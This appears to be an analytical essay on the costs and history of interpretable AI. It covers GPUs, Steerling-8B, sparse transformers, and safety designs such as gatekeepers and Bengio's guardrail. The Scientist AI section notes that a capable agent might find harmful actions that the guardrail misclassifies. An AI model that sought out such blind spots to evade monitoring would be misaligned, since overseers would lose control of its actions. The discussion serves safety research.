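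GPUs run symbolic reasoning much less efficiently than neural networks, according to measurements on systems that combine the two. In *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), symbolic operations typically kept less than 10% of a GPU's arithmetic units busy. *NSFlow* (2025) reports that the symbolic part of NVSA, a system that solves visual puzzles, did 19% of the arithmetic but took 87% of the time, so each operation took nearly 30 times as long as in the neural part. *REASON* (2026) notes that symbolic and probabilistic calculations often involve mostly zeros, at irregular positions, so the processor makes many scattered memory accesses for little arithmetic. All three papers argue for new chip designs, which gave the researchers a reason to choose systems that GPUs handle badly, but it is hard to attribute such a large effect to that choice alone.

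GPUs do help tree ensembles to some extent. *XGBoost* (2018) calls prediction with trees a "relatively poor fit" for a GPU, yet its GPU version was still much faster than its CPU version, partly because CPUs also handle unpredictable branches badly. Zhang, Si and Hsieh (2017), in *GPU-acceleration for Large-scale Tree Boosting*, trained boosted trees seven to eight times faster on a GPU by grouping each feature's values into bins and counting them. That is far less than 70 times, but their CPU machine was probably a 28-core server, which is much more powerful than a dual-core processor. He, Vijaykumar and Thottethodi (2020), in *Booster*, noted that hardware designers had paid little attention to boosted trees despite their wide commercial use. In simulation, the chip they designed for boosted trees was 6.4 times faster than an ideal GPU.

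Branching slows GPUs down, but many interpretable models don't branch. A linear model is a matrix multiplication, and a deformable part model can be rewritten as a convolutional network. A nurse can add up a CURB-65 score without a computer. Hardware may therefore have held back rule-based methods, logic-based methods and searches for the best small decision tree, but it can't explain why Potts models or Hansch equations lost ground to deep learning.

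### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example, and at first they lost. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were too slow to train networks with many layers. The special machines of the 1980s didn't help, because the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation project favoured Lisp and Prolog. These were the languages of expert systems, a form of AI that people could read.

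Hooker argues that the hardware lottery continues because a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have a market. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017, were meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A researcher who wants to test such an idea at full scale must wait longer and pay more for each experiment.

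Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a similar point about the transformer, the design behind today's language models. GPUs made it cheap and convenient to develop, but that doesn't prove that any rival was better.

The history of expert systems is stronger evidence against the view that hardware caused the decline of readable AI. In the 1980s these systems had suitable languages and machines, eager investors and a share of a DARPA programme worth about $1 billion. They failed anyway, because specialists had to write every rule by hand and the programs broke down on cases nobody had foreseen. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive organs because no rule linked the disease to the patient's sex, an error that faster hardware would not have prevented.

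### Software that a newcomer can reuse

Automatic differentiation does the work of backpropagation, finding how each weight affects the error, for any model built from standard operations. Take a toy network with one input, x = 2, and two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5:

hidden value = max(0, w₁ × x) = 6

prediction = w₂ × hidden value = 3

If the correct answer is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4. The program then works backward through the steps. As the prediction rises, the error changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The prediction changes by 6 for each unit of w₂, so the rate for w₂ is −4 × 6 = −24. For w₁ it is −4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4. Raising either weight slightly would therefore reduce the error, and w₂ has the larger effect. In a network with 60 million weights, one backward pass finds all the rates with a few times the computation of one prediction, while testing each weight separately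 would take 60 million predictions.

Seppo Linnainmaa published this procedure in a 1970 master's thesis on numerical errors, unrelated to neural networks. For a long time, researchers using it had to derive the formulas for each new network by hand and program them in a language such as C++. Matlab had a neural network toolbox by the early 1990s, and Hooker dates the first good set of tools to the early 2000s, with Lush and Torch. Google's TensorFlow (2015) and Facebook's PyTorch (2016) then made the calculation automatic and ran it on GPUs. With these tools, a student could change a network's design in a few lines of code and start training it the same day.

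Rules and trees can't use this machinery directly. If a tree splits patients at age 65, moving the split to 65.1 usually changes no predictions, so the rate of change is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the split. Such models need their own search methods.

The larger difference was how much of a method researchers could reuse in another field. Hammett's table of electron-pulling groups is useless for recognising speech, so each field had to build its own features, often over decades. By contrast, researchers can reuse a neural network's code, and sometimes its trained weights, in a new field. The U-Net, designed to outline structures in medical images, became the core of many image generators, and AlphaFold 2 uses the attention mechanism, which came from machine translation. The statistician David Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open contests "frictionless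 reproducibility" and considers it the main reason the field has advanced so quickly.

Other methods had convenient software too. Free packages for random forests, XGBoost and explainable boosting machines run on any table with a few lines of code. So reusable software helped deep learning most on inputs such as sound and images, where someone would otherwise have had to design the features.

### Money, computing power and people

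Companies now build nearly all the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them on their own, and universities produced one. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list leaves some out. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, so outsiders have less to reuse than they did a few years ago.

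The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia hardware provides more than 60% of it. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Private investment has since grown far beyond that, and Quartz reports the index's latest figure for the United States as $285.9 billion. None of these sources gives a separate figure for spending on interpretable methods.

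Industry still hires most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, but universities' share has recently grown. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new PhDs rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024 and that all the growth went to academia. It also reports that the share going to industry stayed flat, which is inconsistent with that growth. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* gives the shares from the same report, and industry's fell from 77% in 2022 to 62.75% in 2024. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and 62.75% of 122 is about 77, so the number going to industry stayed flat, not the share.

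Papers that use more computing power are also more likely to win awards, at least in language research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 5,357 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 111 won awards. Using ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of an award, which would raise a 2% chance to about 3.4%. Newer GPUs made no clear difference. The paper does not claim that extra GPUs cause awards, and well-equipped laboratories presumably also attract strong researchers.

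### Narrowing in AI and in other sciences

Several studies have examined whether AI research has become less varied. Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the range of topics had stopped growing. They also found that work involving companies was narrower and more influential than purely academic work, and emphasised methods that need a lot of data and computing. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) describes a study by Bernard Koch and colleagues of how researchers choose test data. Researchers in most areas were concentrating on fewer datasets, and datasets created by about a dozen institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

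In the largest study, which covers science in general, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers. They reported in 2026 that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI-assisted research covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. The range is probably narrower because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so scientists who use it gather around the same questions. The study can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who use it and those who don't. It also counts all machine learning as AI, including methods older than deep learning.

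A field can narrow because its researchers have found something that works, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks are only one of several causes of narrowing. But fewer people then try the abandoned methods, which makes it harder to notice if one of them would now do better.

### Which forces created the lead

Timing rules out some explanations, since a force that arrived after deep learning was ahead can't have put it there. Images are the clearest case:

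| Force | Role up to AlexNet in 2012 | Role afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs and a common score | Drew researchers to the winning method |
| Graphics processors | Made training affordable for a university team | Manufacturers designed new chips around networks |
| Software frameworks | Small: Alex Krizhevsky wrote the GPU code himself | Let other fields reuse the method |
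| Company money | Small | Paid for much larger models and datasets |

AlexNet took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. If training had been 70 times slower, it would have taken about a year, and Krizhevsky and colleagues could not have tried many designs. Graphics processors and labelled data therefore helped to create deep learning's lead in image recognition, while software frameworks and company money mostly widened it. Google had founded its deep learning group only in 2011, and Facebook followed in 2013.

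Money entered other fields earlier. Microsoft, Google and IBM took part in the first large speech experiments and supplied some of the data. In protein research, an academic team's network had already more than doubled the precision of a Potts model by 2017, and DeepMind's resources then greatly widened that lead. For large language models, money is part of the cause, since hardly anyone outside large companies can afford to train one.

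In two of the six cases, these forces achieved little without relevant data. Networks for predicting the effects of gene perturbation had GPUs, modern frameworks, data from millions of cells and company backing, but still performed worse than a simple sum. Tree ensembles stayed ahead of deep learning on tabular data, even though the same chips and software were available throughout the 2010s.

It is harder to judge whether a readable method could have caught up with more support. Neural networks did so after years of poor scores, so poor scores in one decade don't rule this out. But some readable approaches fell short despite generous support, including expert systems and physical simulation of protein folding, which had its own supercomputer.

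Better hardware is most likely to help methods for which computing is a known bottleneck, such as the slow searches for the sparsest possible model that Billa and colleagues tested. These searches involve a lot of branching, which GPUs do badly, so better hardware might allow them to handle larger problems, though it would not necessarily make the resulting models more accurate.

A learning curve would be the most direct test of whether interpretable methods lost ground because of underinvestment or because of the form of their models. Researchers would give an interpretable method and a deep network the same data and tuning effort, then increase the data and computing power in steps. If the interpretable method's error kept falling at least as fast as the network's, underinvestment would be a plausible explanation. If it levelled off early, the form of the model would be the more likely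 problem. Speech recognition would be a good place to try this, because deep networks could already detect about twenty phonetic properties by 2012. Researchers could build a recogniser that has to represent every word in terms of those properties, train it on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of speech, and plot its errors beside those of an ordinary network.

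## What it costs to build interpretable language models

A developer who wants an interpretable language model can train one to be readable from the start, or train an ordinary one and try to understand it afterwards. Training for readability usually carries a safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance from building a system in a safer way than the cheapest competitive one. The company Guide Labs reports a fairly small tax for its model Steerling-8B, but most of that model's computation is still opaque. OpenAI researchers have built much more readable networks, but these need 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power.

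### A fixed tax and a growing one

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts tokens. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1 gives zero. Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power, C. The simplest formula for this, known as a scaling law, is:

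loss = a × C^(−b)

Suppose an opaque design has b = 0.050 and a readable one has b = 0.045, with a = 1 for both. To match an opaque model that used computing power C, the readable model needs C^(0.050/0.045), or about C^1.111, which is about C^0.111 times as much.

| Computing power of the opaque model (arbitrary units) | Its loss | Loss of a readable model with the same computing power | Extra computing power the readable model needs to match it |
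|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.501 | 0.537 | 4.6 times |
| 10¹² | 0.251 | 0.288 | 21.5 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.126 | 0.155 | 100 times |

A small difference in the exponent thus means that the readable model needs a growing multiple of the other model's computing power as scale increases. Now suppose that both designs have b = 0.050, but the readable model's loss is always 5% higher. To match the other model's loss, it needs 1.05^(1/0.050) = 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 times the computing power, at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two designs form parallel lines. This multiple is larger than "5%" suggests, but developers can plan for it because it stays fixed. If the multiple grows, readable models fall further behind with each generation.

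### The concept bottleneck in Steerling-8B

A concept bottleneck network first predicts named concepts, c, from the input, x, and then predicts the answer, y, from those concepts alone:

c = φ(x), y = ψ(c)

If ψ is a weighted sum, a person can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, but the first step, φ, is usually an ordinary opaque network. A strict bottleneck often loses accuracy because the named concepts leave out information that the task needs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of readable designs, describes a common remedy, which is to add a side channel that carries the missing information past the concepts. The survey still classifies these hybrids as interpretable, but says they give up some fidelity for capability.

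Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights, is a hybrid of this kind. According to its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merged them into its list of 33,732 concepts, and used a small network to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

The main part of the model, a transformer, turns the text into a list of numbers, h, for each position. An ordinary model would convert h directly into a score for every possible next token. Steerling-8B first uses h to estimate how active each labelled concept is (kᵢ, between 0 and 1), and does the same for about 101,000 unlabelled concepts that it discovers during training (uⱼ). Each concept has its own vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The model then rewrites h as:

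h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The residual, ε, is whatever the concepts failed to reproduce. The score for a token y is the product of h with that token's weights, W_y, so the score splits exactly into three parts:

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

For example, suppose the text is "Alice likes ice" and the token is "cream". If the concept "dessert" has an activity of 0.9 and Kᵢ·W_y is 2, it adds 1.8 to the score. If the other labelled concepts add 0.2, the unlabelled ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5, the total is 4.0. Switching off "dessert" at this stage lowers the score by exactly its 1.8 contribution, to 2.2.

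The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to learn which tokens express a concept. If the concept "dessert" has activities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 at three tokens, the probability that it appears somewhere is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.91. Training pushes this probability towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. Training also pushes the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and sometimes removes the residual so that the model relies on it less.

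The split explains only the last step of the computation. It doesn't show why "dessert" was active. The transformer determines that, and the concept module accounts for only about 4% of the weights. A concept can also include information that its name doesn't indicate. Guide Labs describes a "sports" concept that also holds information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a person reading the label would misunderstand what influenced the output.

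### How much of a prediction has a label

Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876, meaning that on average the concepts account for about 88% of the size of each score and the residual for about 12%. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and the final model uses up to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token. In the "ice cream" example, the figure would be (2.0 + 1.5) / 4.0 = 0.875. It would be the same if the labelled concepts had contributed only 0.2 and the unlabelled ones 3.3. The share from concepts with human-readable names could therefore be much lower than 88%.

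After training, people still have to work out what the unlabelled concepts mean, so this part of the model needs post-hoc explanation, much as an ordinary network does. Some of these concepts may be easy to understand, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50.

The labels also vary in quality. In a study of 100 labelled concepts, nine people read lists of words typical of each concept without seeing its name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a follow-up on 34 of the concepts, people rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names that other people had written. So the names usually suit the words, but some of the lists don't form a clear concept.

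Removing the residual would make the model easier to interpret, but training without it lowered accuracy. Among models of about 1.5 billion weights, the version with a residual scored about 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, and the version without one scored about 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model trained without the residual lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. However, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that switching the residual off in the finished model of the same name had only a small effect on several tests. The residual may therefore matter more for learning than for answering the questions in those tests.

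### What the scaling experiments measured

In December 2025, Guide Labs first described its interpretability tax as fixed. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compared models with and without a concept module at three sizes and found nearly parallel scaling lines. The design had no residual, and the company later found that leaving it out did lasting damage to performance. The parallel lines are therefore weak evidence about the tax on Steerling-8B.

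The later technical report has a more detailed comparison that covers both autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in several masked tokens together. For each type, Guide Labs trained models of different sizes at four levels of computing power, with and without the concept module, and fitted a scaling law to the best results.

| Type of model | Concept module | Exponent | Fall in loss for ten times the computing power |
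|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | No | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Autoregressive | Yes | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | No | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion | Yes | −0.072 | 15.3% |

Guide Labs concludes that readability imposes no "scaling tax" because it shifts the exponents by only a small, fixed amount. But as the invented example showed, a fixed shift in an exponent changes the gap between readable and opaque models as they grow. Here the shift favours the readable models, so taken literally, it means that they would catch up with the opaque ones and then overtake them.

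Guide Labs doesn't expect that to happen. It attributes the steeper exponents to the smallest readable models, which are overloaded because the list of concepts is the same length at every model size. When the transformer has about 10 million weights, for example, the concept module makes up 89% of the model's total. The overload shrinks as models grow, so the loss falls unusually fast at first.

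Steerling-8B used about 250 times the computing power of the largest interpretable models in the experiments, and its results confirm that the steep fall in loss did not last. Extending the simple scaling law predicted a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula, in which the loss levels off, predicted 2.61.

The interpretable design's disadvantage shrinks at first as the model outgrows its long list of concepts, and these early gains could hide a slightly worse scaling exponent at large sizes. If so, the performance penalty would eventually grow with scale. The experiments show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't establish that it stays fixed. The most direct check would be to train a copy of Steerling-8B without the concept module on the same data. Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with six open models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times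 as much computing power.

| Model | Average of seven tests (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about six points, or roughly 10%, behind. It is almost 16 points behind the best of them, and all six are old by 2026 standards. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the school mathematics test. Without that test, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Extra mathematics in its final stage of training helped raise its score on the test from 14.0% to 44.4%.

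This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability, because the models also differ in data and training methods. Guide Labs also made some ordinary mistakes. It hid too many tokens late in the main training run, and Steerling-8B's general knowledge score fell by about a quarter from its peak before further training restored it.

The scaling experiments also leave out two possible drawbacks of building a readable model. Labelling the training text required computing power too, though running the small labelling network probably took only about 2% as much as training. The choice of a diffusion model may matter more. Guide Labs chose this type partly because masked tokens make it easier to test which words in the prompt influenced an answer, but the experiments only compare models of the same type. If diffusion models are less capable for the same computing power, choosing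 one for readability also sacrifices some capability.

More computing power did not make the models harder to interpret, by Guide Labs' own measures. The company's *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detected labelled concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from unlabelled ones. More training data brought the concepts' vectors closer to the meanings of their names. A language model rated this match 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B.

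The readable design also lets a user steer the model by strengthening a concept inside it. At first, steering scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Further training raised the steering score to 1.15, nearly the same as prompting.

All these results come from Guide Labs, which developed the model and calls itself a "product-focused research company". But it published the model's weights in February 2026, so outsiders can test the labels and the split themselves.

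### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's researchers tried to make the whole computation readable, including the steps that Steerling-8B leaves to an ordinary transformer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

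The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do it while all other units were frozen at their average values and so could not vary with the text. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

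A person can follow every step of the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention unit uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model writes the matching mark.

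A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. If two opening brackets each count as 1, their average over 10 tokens is 0.2, but over 100 tokens it is only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that a long enough list would push the average below the threshold and cause a mistake. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary, opaque models of similar ability.

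Gao and colleagues chose three seemingly simple tasks to study in detail and spent about a day on each circuit. Even so, the bracket circuit has many connections to the rest of the network, and they doubted anyone could have found it without knowing the task beforehand. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better software could narrow the gap, but graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, and the researchers who trained these models doubt that such networks will ever match the efficiency or abilities of the leading models. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, so gains in one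 don't always require losses in the other.

### Converting an existing model

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapts B-cos networks from image recognition to language models, using less computation than training a model from scratch. It converts the units of an already trained language model to the B-cos form, then fine-tunes the model for a particular task. A person can then see how much each word counted for or against the answer, as with the pixels of an image. In the paper's tests, accuracy stayed close to that of conventional fine-tuning.

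Listing the words that most influenced a model's output adds little cost because a developer can use an existing model instead of training a new one. But such a list explains much less than a circuit does. It might show that "not" counted against a positive review without showing how the network combined "not" with the words around it.

The 2026 survey puts these designs in three families. B-cos networks use operations with a clear mathematical meaning, concept bottlenecks name internal quantities, and sparse training divides the network into small circuits. Their costs are hard to compare because they make different things readable. A weight-sparse network costs vastly more than Steerling-8B, but it can expose a whole calculation, while Steerling-8B exposes only the final step.

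### Reading ordinary networks after training

If people can understand ordinary networks well enough after training, developers have little reason to accept the drawbacks of building interpretable ones. The usual difficulty is that a neuron, a single unit of the network, often appears to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic (2025) therefore first identify features, which are patterns with a clear meaning, and then trace the circuits through which these features interact.

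Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. It also warns that the researchers' tools could produce patterns that were not in the underlying model.

Interpreting a language model would be easier if single neurons turned out to have clear meanings. Because neurons are part of the model's own computation, researchers could interpret them directly, without needing a second network that only approximates that computation.

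Someone who knows what each neuron does may still not know how the neurons work together. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights, the connections between units. Many of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation, far more than in ordinary models. This suggests that an ordinary network's connections could stay hard to follow even if its neurons were readable, though the ordinary models tested were small and the result may not hold for large ones.

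Some concepts may also be too complex to describe with a list of neurons. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes days of the week and months of the year as loops in a network's internal space. Someone looking at one neuron at a time might see pieces of a loop and miss its overall shape. Steerling-8B could have a similar problem, since it gives each concept a single direction.

Guide Labs argues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable because ordinary training does nothing to make them true. For example, researchers can train a small classifier to detect a concept in a network's internal numbers, but the network may never use that information. Guide Labs also cites a 2026 study in which sparse autoencoders, the tool that revealed concepts in protein models, found different features when trained from different random weights.

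These are strong objections to trusting an explanation just because it sounds plausible. Researchers can partly answer them by changing a unit and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test works for small parts of a network, but according to the survey, it is hard to combine many such results into an account of the whole model.

Steerling-8B avoids these problems only for its labelled concepts. Another training run could discover different unlabelled ones, and explaining the transformer beneath them would still require post-hoc methods. Making part of a network readable can also leave other information in places that are harder to inspect. Anthropic's SoLU, an earlier design, changed the function that each neuron computes, which made some features line up with single neurons. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a discussion of the design, raises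 the possibility of a second group of features that don't line up with neurons and have a large effect only when the readable ones are absent.

### Using a readable network to explain an ordinary one

Gao and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches by training a small sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each network's internal numbers into the other's. They took the unit in the sparse network that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, produced a weaker effect.

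Training a bridged network to cover everything a leading model does would be too expensive, so the researchers suggest starting with a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Users would still run the ordinary model at its full ability, and the developer would bear the extra expense of interpretability only for the sparse network. But the explanation would again be post hoc, and it could miss any part of the ordinary model's computation that the bridges failed to translate.

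## Whether AI systems designed for proof or explicit reasoning can compete

AI can now prove, at a reasonable cost, that ordinary software won't fail in particular ways, but nobody has built a general-purpose AI system that comes with a proof of its own safety. The best-known proposals for getting closer are guaranteed safe AI, the British Safeguarded AI programme and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. All three use opaque neural networks for much of the work and rely on other parts of the design for safety.

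### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, defines guaranteed safe AI as systems with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves like the model.

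Take an invented water tank that overflows above 10 metres. Each minute, a neural network chooses how much water to let in, enough to raise the level by up to 1 metre, and users draw off between 0.2 and 0.4 metres. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. A small program, the gatekeeper, checks each choice against the worst case in the world model, in which users draw only 0.2:

level + inflow − 0.2 ≤ 10

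If the level is 9.5 metres and the network outputs an inflow of 1, the level could reach 10.3 in the worst case, so the gatekeeper lets in nothing. The tank starts at 10 metres or less. If the level is at most 10 in one minute, it will also be at most 10 in the next, because the gatekeeper allows only choices that pass the check, and letting in nothing always passes. This proves that the tank can't overflow in this world model, whatever the network outputs.

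People have to get the world model right, though they don't have to understand the network. This world model leaves out the weather, so if a storm adds 0.3 metres of rain, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake.

People can write the world model by hand, as here, or a system can learn it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. If the symbolic version is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres a minute, the gatekeeper can lower its limit to 9.9 and the proof still holds. But researchers can measure that error only in conditions they have data for.

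### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, set out to put this approach into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. Under the original 2024 plan, teams would build a language for world models and proofs, train AI systems to use it, and apply the result to valuable real-world tasks. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

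In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme just before applications closed. The programme's director explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that ARIA would probably have chosen no team, because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026 by Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million saved to proof tools. Ammann also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for production software and hardware.

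In the revised plan, people design the modelling language and the proof checker, and they review the specifications. AI agents do most of the remaining work. When a neural network controls a system such as a power grid, even these agents may not find a conventional proof. The plan is then to train a second network to find a certificate, a function that behaves like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the function's value falls at every step, the system must settle into a safe state. Checking such a function is much easier than finding one, which is hard.

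Ammann treats the programme's main demonstrations as still to come, and its funding ends in 2027. Her best evidence that the approach can work is an older DARPA project. In that project, seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

### Scientist AI

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build an AI system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. LawZero bases the design on the idea that a system can understand the world, however deeply, without preferring one outcome over another.

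The main component is the Predictor, a network that estimates how probable a statement is, given everything in its training data. People design the form of the data, the training objective and the argument for safety, and the network learns the probabilities. The data record who asserted what. An ordinary language model learns to imitate the sentence "The bridge is safe", whereas the Predictor would learn from the fact that a certain engineer wrote it, which is true even if the engineer lied and the bridge is unsafe. Bengio argues that a network trained this way can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself.

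LawZero plans to use the system as a guardrail, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). It would estimate the probability that another AI agent's next action is harmful, and block the action if the probability is too high. Suppose an agent is about to delete files that have a 90% chance of being temporary copies and a 10% chance of being customer records. If the risk of harm is 1% for temporary copies and 90% for customer records, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, or 9.9%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the deletion.

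A person can read and dispute each of these statements, but an opaque network calculates the probabilities, so the reasoning is explicit only in the network's output.

So far LawZero has a theory but little evidence from large models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case in July. Later that month, LawZero received computing resources from Nvidia that LawZero described as essential for training core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). The safety case assumes that the Predictor's probabilities are close to correct. A real network will make some errors, and a capable agent might find actions that the guardrail misclassifies as harmless.

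LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. It had raised just over $35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, or about $55 million a day. At that rate, the three companies would have spent LawZero's money in less than a day and ARIA's budget for three and a half years in less than two days.

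### Proofs written by AI

The strongest results in formal proof have come from frontier laboratories' ordinary models. Until recently, proofs about software took an enormous amount of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the original proof of the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs will exit normally,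 with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

Trying to prove a program correct can reveal errors that testing misses. Suppose a program reads a number from its input and copies that many bytes into a space that holds 100. Tests that never try a number above 100 will miss the error. An attempted proof fails because it must cover every possible number, including those above 100. Once someone adds a check that rejects larger numbers, the proof succeeds. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

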